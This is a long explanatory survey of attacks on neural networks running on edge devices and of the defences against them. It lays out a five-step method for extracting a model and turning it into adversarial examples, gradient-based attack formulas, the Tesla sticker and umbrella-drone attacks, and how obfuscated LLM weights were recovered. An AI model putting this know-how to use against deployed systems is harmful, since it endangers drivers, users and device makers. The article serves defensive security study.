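Local processing hides the user's prompt from the cloud provider and from anyone watching the network. Cloud models also have side channels. Alhalawani and colleagues cite an attack that infers a prompt's topic from the size and timing of encrypted messages, and the attacker can be far from the user.

Processing data locally does not protect it from someone who can put a probe against the circuit board. On current evidence, an attacker could not realistically read a question from across a room. *Kraken* had to combine hundreds of thousands of traces to detect the influence of a weight at a greater distance from the board, and a user may ask a question only once.

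Shared devices in clinics, offices and public places are more exposed, because an employee or repair technician could hide a probe inside the case and collect the recordings later. A hidden camera or microphone would often be easier even there, and would record the exact words. A probe is more useful when the attacker cannot see or hear the user, or when the device processes data that never appear on a screen, such as readings from a medical sensor. Manufacturers of such devices should not rely on local processing alone to keep those data private.

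## How does a model taken from one device endanger others that run it?

When many devices run the same model, an input that fools one of them will probably fool the rest. An attacker who holds one device can therefore prepare an attack in private and use it on devices they have never touched. The full attack has five steps:

1. Extract the architecture, and as many weights as possible, from the device in hand.
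2. Build a surrogate model from them, and train whatever is missing.
3. Use the surrogate's gradients to compute adversarial examples.
4. Test these on the device in hand and keep the ones that work.
5. Present them to the other devices.

An attacker who has copied the complete model can skip the second step and use the copy itself.

### Computing an adversarial example

Starting from an ordinary input, the attacker follows the gradient of the loss L, which measures how far the surrogate M is from giving the wrong answer y. A common method, projected gradient descent, does this in many small steps:

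xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ − α · sign(∇L(M(xₖ), y)))

The method uses only the sign of the gradient ∇L at each pixel. It moves every pixel by the step size α in the direction that lowers the loss, and the clip function then limits each pixel's total change from its original value to ε. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer can set y to the correct answer and move the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

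Qaiss and colleagues used 75 steps in their tests. Each step changed a pixel's brightness by 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, and no pixel could end up more than 5 levels from its original value, a change a person would hardly notice.

Small changes to a picture's values can have a large combined effect on a network's score because there are so many of them. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker shifts each value by 5/255 in the direction that raises the score, the total rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 5/255, or about 0.6. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about 0.01. Over a small step, a real network behaves much like a weighted sum, and the gradient shows which way to shift each value.

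### What knowing the architecture is worth

An attacker who has recovered only the architecture has to train their own weights, so an adversarial example that fools the resulting surrogate model may not fool the victim model.

Hu and colleagues measured how much knowing the architecture helps an attacker. They attacked ResNet18 using 100 pictures from each of ten classes in ImageNet, a large public collection. They tried to make it assign each picture to a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any mistake at all. Each adversarial example had to fool four surrogates at once, because a picture that fools four networks is more likely to fool a fifth.

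| Architectures of the four surrogates | Success against ResNet18 |
|---|---|
| A mixture (SqueezeNet, Inception, AlexNet, DenseNet) | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| ResNet family, without ResNet18 itself | 43% |
| Architectures extracted from the victim | 75.9% |

Much of the improvement came from knowing the model's family. An attacker who reads in a product's documentation that it uses some kind of ResNet could succeed 43% of the time without a probe, and extraction raised this to 75.9%. In a separate test with one pair of classes, Hu and colleagues picked sets of four surrogate models at random. These sets succeeded 17% of the time on average and 34% at best, and every set that succeeded more than 20% of the time included a ResNet.

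This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues, who found that the choice of layers made relatively little difference to a surrogate's accuracy. But two networks with different architectures can be equally accurate and still have different weaknesses, and adversarial examples depend on those weaknesses.

The experiment tests only part of the threat that Hu and colleagues call "Hack-one, Attack-All-Others". A single ResNet18 in the laboratory represented all the other devices, and it received the altered pictures as files rather than through a camera. Hu and colleagues also don't say which data they used to train the surrogates. If they used the victim's own training data, an attacker without it would probably do worse.

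### What the weights add

If an attacker has the model's exact weights, any adversarial example that works on the copy also works on the original, provided both receive the same input and calculate in the same way.

An approximate copy of a model can be as useful to an attacker as an exact one. Qaiss and colleagues compared adversarial examples made with an exact copy of their small image classifier, a surrogate trained in the ordinary way on the same public pictures, and copies recovered from simulated power traces. Examples from the ordinary surrogate were less effective than those from the exact copy. Examples from the recovered copies were as effective as those from the exact copy once the attack had enough traces to make the recovered copies as accurate as the original.

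They also computed adversarial examples on their partly retrained copies. The more layers they had recovered, the more often these examples fooled the original. With fewer layers, the success rate fell towards that of an ordinary surrogate. One likely reason is that two networks with the same early layers also share many weaknesses.

However, these copies came from traces without noise, and with realistic noise the attack got most weights wrong even in the first layer. At present, an attacker who has to measure the chip would probably gain little from the weights. The danger is much greater when the device stores its model in a readable file.

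### Why not simply test inputs on the device?

An attacker who holds the device can already run its model on as many inputs as they like, so it is not obvious why they would need a copy.

Even a poor surrogate is useful to an attacker who can test adversarial examples on the device before using them on anyone else. Examples made with the mixed surrogates in Hu and colleagues' experiment worked about one time in seven. An attacker who can use any picture could prepare a few dozen, try them on the device and keep the handful that work. A better surrogate matters more to someone who needs one particular picture to work, such as a photograph of their own face.

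Testing on the device also covers parts of the system that a copy of the network leaves out, such as the camera that films the object and the software that adjusts the picture. The attacker therefore sees the result of the whole process.

The main advantage of a copy is speed. Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

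Here L(x) is the loss calculated from the device's answer to input x, and h·eᵢ is a small change to pixel i alone. Each pixel takes two queries, so a single step of the attack on a 1280 × 960 picture would take about 2.5 million queries, or 28 days at one query a second. Practical methods save time by estimating the gradient for only some of the pixels, but they still need many queries. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute the whole gradient with one forward and one backward pass, usually in a fraction of a second, and can run many copies at once.

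The formula also requires the device to report its scores. If the device returns only the winning label, a small change to one pixel usually leaves that label unchanged, so the estimate is zero. Some slower methods need only the label.

### Reading the scores with a probe

*When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (Coqueret and Sentieys, 2023) describes a way to obtain the scores from a device that does not report them. The target was an ARM Cortex-M7 microcontroller that recognised handwritten digits with an 8-bit network. Before converting the ten scores into probabilities, the software finds the largest by loading them from memory one at a time and comparing each with the largest so far. An electromagnetic probe can pick up traces of these values.

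The attacker first needs a profiling device that runs the same software library as the target. A trained network rarely produces high scores, so the researchers changed the library's code to make every score value equally common. They then recorded 1.9 million traces and trained a small network to read the scores from them. On the target, they recovered all ten scores from five traces of the same input. The attacker does not need to know the model's architecture or weights, and can reuse the same preparation against other models that run on the same chip and library.

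Coqueret and Sentieys fed the scores into an existing method that uses the formula above to estimate gradients. They compared the results with those of an ordinary surrogate, which had the same architecture as the victim and was trained on 6,000 pictures labelled by the device.

| | Scores read with a probe | Ordinary surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples that fooled the device | 100% | 56.6% |
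| Average size of the change | 7.54 | 5.80 |
| Requests to a device | 1.9 million | 6,000 |

The 100% success rate overstates the method's strength, because the method keeps changing a picture until the device misclassifies it. Every finished example therefore works by definition, and the researchers note that 10,000 rounds were sometimes too few to finish one. The changes were also larger than those made with the surrogate. An attacker could get a set that always works with far fewer requests by testing examples made with the surrogate on the device and keeping the successful ones.

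Reading the scores therefore makes most sense when the attacker has no suitable pictures for training a surrogate, or has to fool the model with one specific input. Coqueret and Sentieys did not compare their attack with the obvious alternative, methods that need only the predicted label.

### Fooling a Tesla by trial and error

The best-documented attack on a commercial product relied on testing inputs instead of computing gradients. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), a report by Keen Security Lab at the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes how researchers gained full control of the Autopilot computer in a Tesla Model S through a software flaw. The firmware was unencrypted, so they could read the description of the neural network that detects rain and switches on the wipers.

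Even so, the researchers had to treat the network as a black box, because Tesla had converted its calculations from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers and some layers existed only as compiled code for the graphics processor. They could run the network on the car but could not readily compute gradients from it. They considered estimating the gradients or training a surrogate, but each query took at least a second, which made both methods too slow.

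They used a search method called particle swarm optimisation instead. It starts with 50 random patterns of faint noise, adds each one to a camera picture and runs the result through the car's network to get a score for how likely it is to be raining. The search then shifts each pattern towards both its own best version so far and the best version of any of the 50. The wipers started at a score of about 0.25. One search raised the score for a dry windscreen from 0.0113 to 0.8204, with almost no visible change to the picture.

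These patterns worked only when the researchers inserted them directly into the computer. To fool the car from outside, they put a display in view of its camera and ran the search on the whole system. Fine black-and-white noise had little effect, perhaps because the camera could not resolve it. A coarser pattern that resembled the texture of water turned the wipers on.

The researchers then tried to fool the car's lane detection system. They could make it miss a lane, but only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. It was easier to make it detect a lane that wasn't there. While the car was steering itself, a few small stickers on the road at an intersection led it into the oncoming lane.

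Both attacks work on a car whose computer nobody has broken into. According to Bloomberg (2019), Tesla said it had fixed a separate flaw that let the researchers steer the car remotely, and that the other findings were not real-world concerns. The stickers seem harder to dismiss than the wipers, since any car with the same software would probably misread them the same way. But the Keen report lists only one test car, so it does not show that the attack works on a second one.

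### Why identical models fail together

A trained network normally gives the same answer to the same input, so if a hundred cameras run the same model and receive the same picture, they will either all get it right or all get it wrong.

Suppose an altered picture has a 30% chance of fooling any given model. If a hundred cameras run unrelated models, the picture will fool about 30 of them and has practically no chance of fooling them all. If they run the same model, it has a 30% chance of fooling every camera. The average number of failures is the same, but when the cameras share a model, an attacker who has one of them can find out in advance which pictures fool them all.

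Identical models also make poor backups for each other. If two cameras each miss 1 in 100 intruders and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same intruder in only 1 in 10,000 cases. If they run the same model and have nearly the same view, both could miss the same intruder in close to 1 in 100 cases. Using separately trained models reduces this problem but does not remove it, because some adversarial examples transfer between them.

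In practice, two devices rarely receive exactly the same input, even if they run the same model. Several differences can stop an attack from carrying over:

- **Cameras.** Lenses and sensors vary between products and slightly between units. A pattern that depends on fine detail may disappear in a blurrier picture.
- **Preprocessing.** Software usually adjusts a picture before the network receives it. Tesla's cameras recorded a wide range of brightness, which the software compressed to suit the network. The Keen researchers found that this step had changed since earlier software versions, and that the program could process different cameras' pictures differently.
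- **Number formats.** If the software rounds each pixel to one of 256 brightness levels, a change of less than half a level disappears. Coqueret and Sentieys suspect that such rounding is why their attack needed fairly large changes. Two chips may also store the same trained weights in different formats, which makes the two models slightly different.
- **Updates.** A new version may contain retrained weights. This helps little against an attacker who owns the device, because it probably receives the update too. It helps more if the attacker's device was stolen or captured and has been offline since.
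- **Viewing conditions.** Distance, angle and lighting change which pixels the pattern covers and how bright they are.

An attacker with a copy of the model can prepare for many of these differences. Instead of lowering the loss for one picture, they look for a pattern δ that lowers its average over many simulated conditions t:

average over t of L(M(t(x + δ)), y)

Each transformation t might tilt, darken, blur or shrink the picture. A pattern that works under hundreds of simulated conditions is more likely to work in the street. Finding such a pattern takes a very large number of gradient calculations, which is one of the best reasons for an attacker to have a copy of the model instead of only a device to test.

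### An umbrella that attracts drones

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested how well such patterns work outdoors against drones that follow a person automatically. The drone's network draws a box around the person in each video frame, and the drone flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone comes closer, as though the person had moved away. The attacker opens an umbrella with a printed pattern that makes the network draw a much smaller box inside the umbrella. The drone then comes close enough for the attacker to catch it with a net gun or knock it down.

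The researchers computed the patterns with full access to four publicly available tracking networks. They used videos of two people in two places and adjusted the patterns to work at different distances. In one version, the box keeps shrinking as the drone approaches. In tests on two of the networks, this version always brought the drone within half a metre of the umbrella, while patterns without the shrinking box never did. For safety, a person carried the drone forwards by hand instead of letting it fly.

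Xie and colleagues then tested their umbrellas on three commercial drones without access to the drones' neural networks, flying each drone ten times. Only one umbrella worked, but it worked on all three drones.

| Drone | Distance at the start | Came within 9 m (range of a net gun) | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 60% |
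| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 80% |

These results are striking for an attacker who knew nothing about the drones' networks, though they come from only ten flights per drone. They show that an attacker does not always have to extract a model. The successful pattern looked like a standing person, so it may have worked by giving the drones a smaller person to follow instead of by exploiting a weakness particular to one model. A plain picture of a person might have had some of the same effect.

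Other tests in the paper better show what access to the model adds. Xie and colleagues scored each pattern on recorded videos by how much it shrank the box. Even a score of 50% can mean that the drone halves its distance. The most powerful patterns, which keep pulling the drone closer, depended most on knowing the exact network. They scored 53.6% on average against the networks they were made for, but only 4.0% against the others. The simpler patterns scored 33.9% and 13.1%, respectively.

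Access to the model also made the patterns effective across more people and places. For comparison, the researchers digitally covered the umbrella with a photograph of the person the drone was following. The photograph scored 36.0% when the person and place matched those in it, but only 12.6% with a different person in a different place. The computed patterns scored 34.0% on people and places absent from their training videos.

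The paper's threat model resembles that of Hu and colleagues, since the attacker buys the same type of drone and extracts its network. Xie and colleagues consider this feasible, but they did not extract the networks of the three commercial drones. An attacker who did might be able to use the stronger patterns on those drones too.

### Drones recovered in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, one side regularly obtains the other's devices. In August 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators had found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in the wreckage of a Russian drone. The object-recognition software was unencrypted, and the investigators could still read it.

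Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting, places the attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. Ukraine's domestic intelligence service showed journalists two such guidance systems, whose Jetson parts were damaged but recognisable. Nvidia said the module was an inexpensive product for civilian robots and machine vision.

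Anyone can buy the Jetson computer used in this military drone, which makes it much easier for an attacker to prepare by profiling an identical device. An army could run the recovered software on an undamaged Jetson and test camouflage or decoys against it, without measuring any signals.

Other weapons contain the same hardware. In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) reported a Jetson Orin module in a new cruise missile and said only that this may indicate the use of AI. In November, Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) listed several types of strike weapon that contain the module. But weapons with the same computer do not necessarily run the same neural network. A missile and a small drone probably have different targets, and even two drones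 of the same type may run different versions of the software.

Readable software also may not include usable weights. The reports do not say whether the investigators recovered a complete network, whether it worked on another Jetson, or whether anyone computed gradients from it. The Keen researchers found that a network can be partly readable but still hard to use for this purpose.

An adversarial pattern would also be harder to use here than against a drone that follows one person. The defenders do not know which vehicle or building a drone will approach, or from which direction, so they would have to put the pattern on many possible targets. The pattern would also have to work at high speed and in poor light, and the other side could retrain the network once it noticed. The defenders could more simply use the recovered model to test which ordinary camouflage already works against it, which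 requires no gradients.

No known public source shows anyone extracting the weights from one physical device and using them against other units in the field. The closest laboratory work is on phone apps, where an attacker can unpack the same weights that run on every other phone with the app. Armies and criminals would have good reason to keep a successful attack secret, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that none has happened.

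## Which protections on the device work, and at what cost?

An attack on a shared model starts with one device, so a manufacturer can prevent it by making the model too hard to extract from any single device. No single measure achieves this, because each hides only one thing, such as the stored file or the contents of memory, and an attacker who holds the device can measure something else.

### Encrypted files and checked software

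Encrypting the stored model, as Apple's Core ML and Samsung's Knox do, mainly prevents theft in bulk. An attacker who wants one particular model can look for the key or for the decrypted model in memory. Nayan and colleagues report that some developers shipped the key in the same app package as the model. Sun and colleagues found decrypted models in memory even when apps had protected them with three layers of encryption.

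A developer can also tie a model to its app. Huang and colleagues describe MMGuard, a tool that changes a model so that it works properly only with a key derived from information about the app and its owner. The tool succeeded on 37 of 43 apps, and initialisation took 50% to 69% longer (449 milliseconds on average). Another tool, DynaMO, disguises the weights. With it, an attack could extract 52.52% of them instead of 98.76%, and memory use rose by 28.1%. Both tools run on a phone that the attacker may control, and the phone must still compute the original function, so a patient attacker can observe the computation.

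Secure boot keeps the attacker's software off the device, which also protects the decrypted model in memory, and it doesn't slow inference. But voltage faults have defeated it on commercial car computers, and even perfect secure boot would not stop an attacker from probing the wires between chips.

### Hiding the contents and addresses of memory

Memory encryption stops a probe on the memory bus from reading the weights, but leaves the addresses visible, and these can reveal the architecture. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides the addresses too. For each block of data the processor requests, ORAM reads several blocks and moves the requested one to a new random location. An observer can no longer tell whether two requests are for the same data, and so can't work out how the layers connect by looking for addresses that the chip writes and later reads.

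In 2019 Hu and colleagues estimated that ORAM uses up to ten times the memory bandwidth, which they considered impractical for graphics processors. If a device can read 25 gigabytes a second and its language model reads one gigabyte of weights for every token, it can produce at most 25 tokens a second. A tenfold increase in memory traffic would reduce this to 2.5. The tenfold figure is an upper estimate for general-purpose ORAM, not a measurement on an edge device. A network reads its weights in a fixed order, so a design built for that order could probably avoid some of the extra traffic.

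ORAM also doesn't hide how memory traffic varies over time, which can be enough to reveal the boundaries between layers. Hiding this would require dummy traffic that keeps the memory connection equally busy throughout the inference. Smaller amounts of random traffic achieve little, since Hu and colleagues could still identify most layers with 30% noise. They suggest adding fake reads of earlier layers' outputs, which would make an attacker see nonexistent connections between layers, but they did not test this.

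Other proposals change the apparent number and size of the layers, or the order in which the chip processes them. Nayan and colleagues point out that such defences usually need low-level hardware changes or entirely new inference software. In 2024 they knew of no industrial defence against this kind of leak.

All these measures protect only the architecture. Many products use a published architecture, so their manufacturers would gain little from slowing the device down to hide it. A small network may not need ORAM if it fits in the chip's own memory.

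### Running the whole model in a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to protect the decrypted model even from an attacker who controls the operating system. The simplest approach is to run the entire network inside the TEE, but large models often do not fit in its limited protected memory. TEEs also tend to run on the main processor, which runs neural networks much more slowly than a graphics processor.

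One solution is to load the model in pieces. According to *TensorShield* (2025), the earlier system Occlumency loads weights only when needed and splits up convolutions. Huang and colleagues describe T-Slices, which cuts layers into slices that fit the protected memory and keeps inactive slices encrypted outside it. GuardiaNN keeps the model encrypted in the memory chips and processes unencrypted data only inside the protected part of the processor. This should also stop a probe on the memory bus from reading the weights.

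Newer systems give the protected software access to the phone's neural-network accelerator. TZ-LLM adds a small driver for the accelerator inside the TEE, resizes the protected memory as needed, and restores the model's weights while other work continues. FlexServe can switch the accelerator between protected and ordinary use. These designs seem more promising than splitting the model, because they do not have to expose any weights to unprotected software.

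### Splitting the model

Many proposals keep only part of the network inside the TEE and run the rest on an ordinary graphics processor. DarkneTZ, for example, protects the layers considered most sensitive. *Amulet* (2025) notes that the part outside the TEE still contains some of what the model learned in training.

Another approach sends all the large multiplications to the graphics processor but disguises the weights first. The TEE keeps the light work, such as the activation functions, and removes the effect of the disguise from the results. If W is a layer's table of weights, X is its input and R is a table of random numbers, the TEE could send out W + R and correct the answer like this:

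XW = X(W + R) − XR

This hides W well, but calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW, so offloading the original multiplication saves the TEE nothing.

Designers therefore use disguises that are cheaper to remove. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that the disguises in seven published schemes all fit one formula:

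disguised W = (W + S + L) · D · Π

S changes a few individual weights. L adds a table built from two much smaller ones. D multiplies each column by its own number, and Π rearranges the columns. For a layer with 768 × 768 weights, L might come from two tables of 768 × 2 numbers. The TEE can then remove L's effect with about 3,000 multiplications per token instead of about 590,000.

### How attackers removed the disguise

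Each column of W holds the weights of one neuron, which an attacker can treat as a vector. Scaling a column or reordering the columns doesn't change any vector's direction, and changing a few of a column's 768 numbers barely changes it. L does turn the vectors, but only within a small set of directions.

An attacker can use a public model to help undo the disguise, because many developers start from one and train it further, which usually leaves most columns pointing in nearly the same direction. Suppose the public model has the columns (3, 4) and (4, −3), and the graphics processor receives the disguised column (5.8, 8.2). The cosine of the angle between two columns is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The disguised column's cosine is about 1.00 with the first public column and −0.03 with the second, so the attacker knows it belongs to the first neuron. The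 attacker can then compare the lengths of the two matching columns to estimate the number by which the TEE multiplied the original.

This method alone does not remove L. Some schemes regularly replace L, D and Π so that an attacker cannot collect many results under the same disguise. Collapse, an attack by Zhou and colleagues, exploits these replacements. It compares four differently disguised copies of the same weights, works out which directions L has affected, and removes them. In a test on the language model BERT, it matched all the columns correctly and recovered L almost perfectly. A short round of training, using at most 1% as much data as the original training, then corrected the remaining errors.

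They tested Collapse on five published schemes and on the full formula, using four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

| What the attacker starts from | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| The victim's real weights | 91.1% |
| Weights recovered from the disguised ones | 90.0% to 90.6%, depending on the scheme |
| The public model only | 62.5% |
| The disguised weights as they are | 39.6% to 41.1%, depending on the scheme |

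The schemes looked safe partly because an attacker who trains directly on the disguised weights does worse than one who ignores them, as the last row shows.

ArrowCloak, one of the five schemes, disguises the weights in several ways at once. Its designers had published an attack on schemes that only scale and rearrange columns. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026) describes a second attack, on ArrowCloak itself, that recovers the weights using only the disguised weights and the public model, without training data or queries to the protected model. Both attacks depend on the public model, so a network trained from scratch would be harder to recover this way.

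Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise, which mixes columns with one another and rows with one another. It reduced the average accuracy of Collapse's copies to 62.2%, about the same as starting from the public model alone. This is weak evidence of security because they did not adapt the attack to the new disguise, as they acknowledge. On one sentiment test, though, the copy still reached 66.9%, compared with 51.2% for the attacker who had only the public model. But 51.2% is barely better than guessing between two answers, so a more careful attacker could probably beat it even without the disguised weights.

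These schemes are also currently slow. In a prototype, one of BERT's 12 blocks took 0.92 seconds with ArrowCloak and 0.90 seconds with the new disguise. The graphics processor's share of the work took only about 0.005 seconds. Moving data in and out of the TEE and removing the disguise took most of the rest. Better software would help, since the prototype ran in Python and sent its data through ordinary sockets. However, using the graphics processor saves little time if the TEE has to process every result.

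### Whether TEEs are meant to resist a probe

Intel and AMD, whose server TEEs leaked keys over the memory bus, exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. Phones and many embedded devices use Arm's TrustZone instead. TrustZone controls which software may use which parts of the memory, but it doesn't encrypt the memory by itself. A chip maker can add encryption, so a device manufacturer has to check whether its chip has it. Without encryption, a probe on the memory wires can read a model that no program outside the TEE could reach.

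The research systems built on these TEEs mostly assume the attacker uses software. Huang and colleagues describe TZ-LLM as protecting against a compromised operating system and against other parts of the device that access memory directly, and FlexServe as protecting against a compromised operating-system kernel. Zhou and colleagues let their attacker control the device and record everything that enters or leaves the TEE, but exclude attacks that measure the hardware. A chip with a TEE still draws power that an attacker can measure, so a device that has to withstand such measurements needs a different kind of protection.

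### Masking a weighted sum

Correlation power analysis works because the attacker can predict the values inside the chip. Masking prevents this by splitting each sensitive value into random shares. Suppose a chip has to multiply the weight w = 3 by the input x = 7, using 8-bit whole numbers that start again at 0 after 255. It picks a random number r, say 200, and calculates x − r = −193, which becomes 63. It then multiplies the two shares separately:

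w · r = 3 · 200 = 600, which becomes 88

w · (x − r) = 3 · 63 = 189

The two results add up to 277, which is 21 modulo 256, the correct product. The chip chooses a new r for every inference. Since r is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, so is x − r, and neither share alone reveals anything about x.

The chip must also keep the two results separate while it adds up the neuron's other products. If it combined them in an ordinary register, the value 21 would appear there, and the attacker could predict it as before. The chip may combine them only where the attacker can't measure the shares or the sum.

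Splitting x protects the user's input but does not fully protect the weight. The attacker can no longer predict the products, but the average number of ones in them still depends on w. If w is odd, w · r takes every value equally often and contains four ones on average. If w is 2, the product is always even and contains 3.5 ones on average, and if w is 128, it contains 0.5. With enough traces, an attacker could measure such differences.

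Someone who wants to steal weights usually knows the input already, so the chip has to split the weight instead. It picks a random number s and calculates s · x and (w − s) · x. In deeper layers, the inputs depend on the secret weights of earlier layers, so the chip has to split both:

w · x = s · r + s · (x − r) + (w − s) · r + (w − s) · (x − r)

Multiplying two values that are each split into two shares takes four multiplications instead of one, plus more random numbers so that the chip reveals nothing when it combines the partial results. The method works only with whole numbers, because floating-point rounding would stop the shares from adding up exactly. That suits the many edge devices that use 8-bit integers.

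An attacker can still combine the signals from when the chip handles each share. Horvath and colleagues call such higher-order attacks a well-known answer to masking in cryptography. Masking works best on a chip that is already noisy, because noise hinders these attacks more than it hinders attacks on an unmasked chip. Doubling the noise means an attacker needs about four times as many traces without masking, but about 16 times as many with two shares.

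### Why ReLU is harder

A chip can calculate a weighted sum on each share of the input separately, but ReLU depends on the sign of the total, which neither share reveals. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, the numbers from 128 to 255 stand for negative values. The shares 100 and 161 add up to 261, which wraps around to 5, while 100 and 151 add up to 251, which stands for −5. ReLU must keep the 5 and replace the −5 with zero, but the chip must not add the shares to find out which total it has.

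It has to work out the sign bit by bit, including every digit carried from one position to the next. Whether there is a carry depends on whether two bits are both 1. If the chip has split these bits into a₁, a₂ and b₁, b₂, this single test becomes

(a₁ AND b₁) ⊕ (a₁ AND b₂) ⊕ (a₂ AND b₁) ⊕ (a₂ AND b₂)

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The chip also needs a new random bit each time, so that no intermediate result gives the answer away. It repeats this for each bit position of every neuron, whereas an unprotected chip only has to look at one bit.

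Horváth, Lauret and colleagues report that researchers have masked the fully connected layers and activation functions of binarised networks, whose single-bit values make masking easier. Brosch and colleagues have built a masked accelerator for fully connected networks with fixed-point numbers. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues say such protections are effective but make chips slower and larger.

### Shuffling, delays and balanced circuits

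Shuffling leaves the values unchanged but performs the multiplications in random order. If a kernel has nine weights, the multiplication the attacker is targeting happens at a given moment in only one run out of nine, on average. The correlation falls to about a ninth, so the attacker needs about 81 times as many traces as on an unprotected chip. An attacker who adds up the signal from all nine moments needs only about nine times as many, because the sum always includes the targeted multiplication.

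Random delays make the same operation appear at different places in different traces. The attacker can often shift the traces until they line up again, as in the BarraCUDA attack on Nvidia's Jetson boards. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues averaged the signal over three to five clock cycles to handle small timing differences on a newer board, which made the leak easier to see. Short delays alone are therefore a weak protection, although they can make other protections harder to attack.

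Chip designers can also reduce the signal itself. In dual-rail logic, each wire is paired with another that carries the opposite value, so the chip always switches one wire of the pair and draws nearly the same current for a 0 as for a 1. This takes more wires and a new chip design. Shielding weakens the radiation outside the device, which helps against a hidden antenna, but the device's owner can remove the shield.

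### A retrofit for Google's Edge TPU

These measures cannot be added to chips already in use. The Edge TPU's software does not let developers change individual instructions, and the chip lacks the operations that masking and ordinary shuffling need. *Stochastic Training for Side-Channel Resilient AI* (Dubey and Aysu, 2025) therefore changes only the network. It gives each layer several sets of weights, and the device chooses among them at random for every inference.

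Layers from separately trained networks don't fit together well, so the researchers trained all versions of the layers at once. For each training example, they picked a random version of each layer and adjusted only the weights that example used. With two versions of each of four layers, the device can run 16 different networks that should all do the same job.

The Edge TPU also can't follow an instruction such as "if r is 1, use a, otherwise use b". Dubey and Aysu built one out of ReLU:

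result = ReLU(r) · a + ReLU(−r) · b

If r is 1, the first ReLU gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the result is a. If r is −1, the result is b.

Choosing each layer at random lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points in the first tests, which used small networks that recognised handwritten digits. *No TPU Left Behind*, a later version of the work by Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, adds a training penalty for versions that are too similar and reports an accuracy loss of less than one percentage point in most settings.

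To measure the leakage, the researchers held an electromagnetic probe over the chip and compared traces for one fixed input with traces for random inputs. They used the same t statistic that Horvath and colleagues had used on the Jetson, and counted values above 4.5 or below -4.5 as a leak. The table shows the highest values from 20,000 traces of two networks. The researchers gave every layer of the CIFAR-10 classifier two versions, but protected only the first two layers of EfficientNet, with three versions each.

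| Layer | CIFAR-10 classifier, unprotected | Protected | EfficientNet, unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 207 | 186 | 511 | 146 |
| Second | 542 | 280 | 285 | 146 |
| Third | 461 | 184 | 316 | 73 |
| Fourth | 318 | 178 | 313 | 73 |
| Fifth | None | None | 285 | 132 |
| Fully connected | 272 | 20 | Not reported | Not reported |

The t values fell in every layer, even in EfficientNet's unprotected ones, which now received varying inputs from earlier layers. But they all stayed far above 4.5, except in a setting that made the versions especially different, where some later layers came close to 4.5 or fell below it. The t statistic grows roughly with the square root of the number of traces, so if it halves, an attacker needs about four times as many traces to detect the same leak. At a value of 280, the leak would probably still be visible in a handful of traces.

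The researchers also derived a formula for predicting the leakage:

t ≤ t₁ / √(c · d² · (V − 1)/V + 1)

Here t₁ is the value without protection, V is the number of versions, d is the smallest distance between the weights of any two versions, and c is a constant found with one test measurement. The formula was checked with two to eight versions and 100,000 traces per setting. For the first layer of the digit network, its predictions were off by an average of about 7. By this formula, going from two versions to eight lowers the limit by at most a quarter if d stays the same, so making the versions more different helps more than adding versions.

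With this protection, inference took 2.6 to 5.6 times as long, and the stored models were 1.04 to 4.3 times as large. The method needs no extra chip area because it doesn't change the chip. Much of the delay comes from running every version's slot and keeping only one result. A developer can limit the overhead by protecting only the most exposed layers.

The researchers did not try to recover any weights, so it is unclear how much harder the protection makes them to steal. It does hide the exact inputs to deeper layers from an attacker, because these depend on which versions ran before. But the attacker needs only one version of each layer, since any combination should give a working model. They could also add up the signals from the different slots, as they would against shuffling. The random choices reach the Edge TPU as ordinary inputs from the board's main processor, so an attacker who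 controls that processor could keep them constant.

The retrofit also does not protect the user's input. It is a reasonable addition to a device already in the field if slower inference is acceptable, but a manufacturer designing a new chip should not rely on it alone.

### The protections compared

| Protection | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Cost | Strength of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
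| Encrypted model file | Copying the file | Decrypted model in memory | Decryption when the model loads | Attacks on real apps, with mixed success |
| Key tied to the app (MMGuard) | Using a copied file | The app's code as it runs | Initialisation 50% to 69% longer | Worked on 37 of 43 apps |
| Secure boot | Running the attacker's software | Buses, power, radiation | Checks at start-up | Voltage faults defeated it on car computers |
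| Memory encryption | Reading data on the memory bus | Addresses, timing and volume | Depends on the chip | Attacks recovered architectures from addresses |
| Oblivious RAM | Linking requests to the same data | Amount of traffic, power, radiation | Up to 10 times the bandwidth | 2019 estimate, not a measurement |
| Random dummy traffic | Exact traffic volumes | Most of the architecture | Extra bandwidth | Layer identification still worked with 30% noise |
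| Whole model in a TEE | Access by other software | Power, radiation, often the memory bus | Slower, with limited memory | Designed mainly against software attacks |
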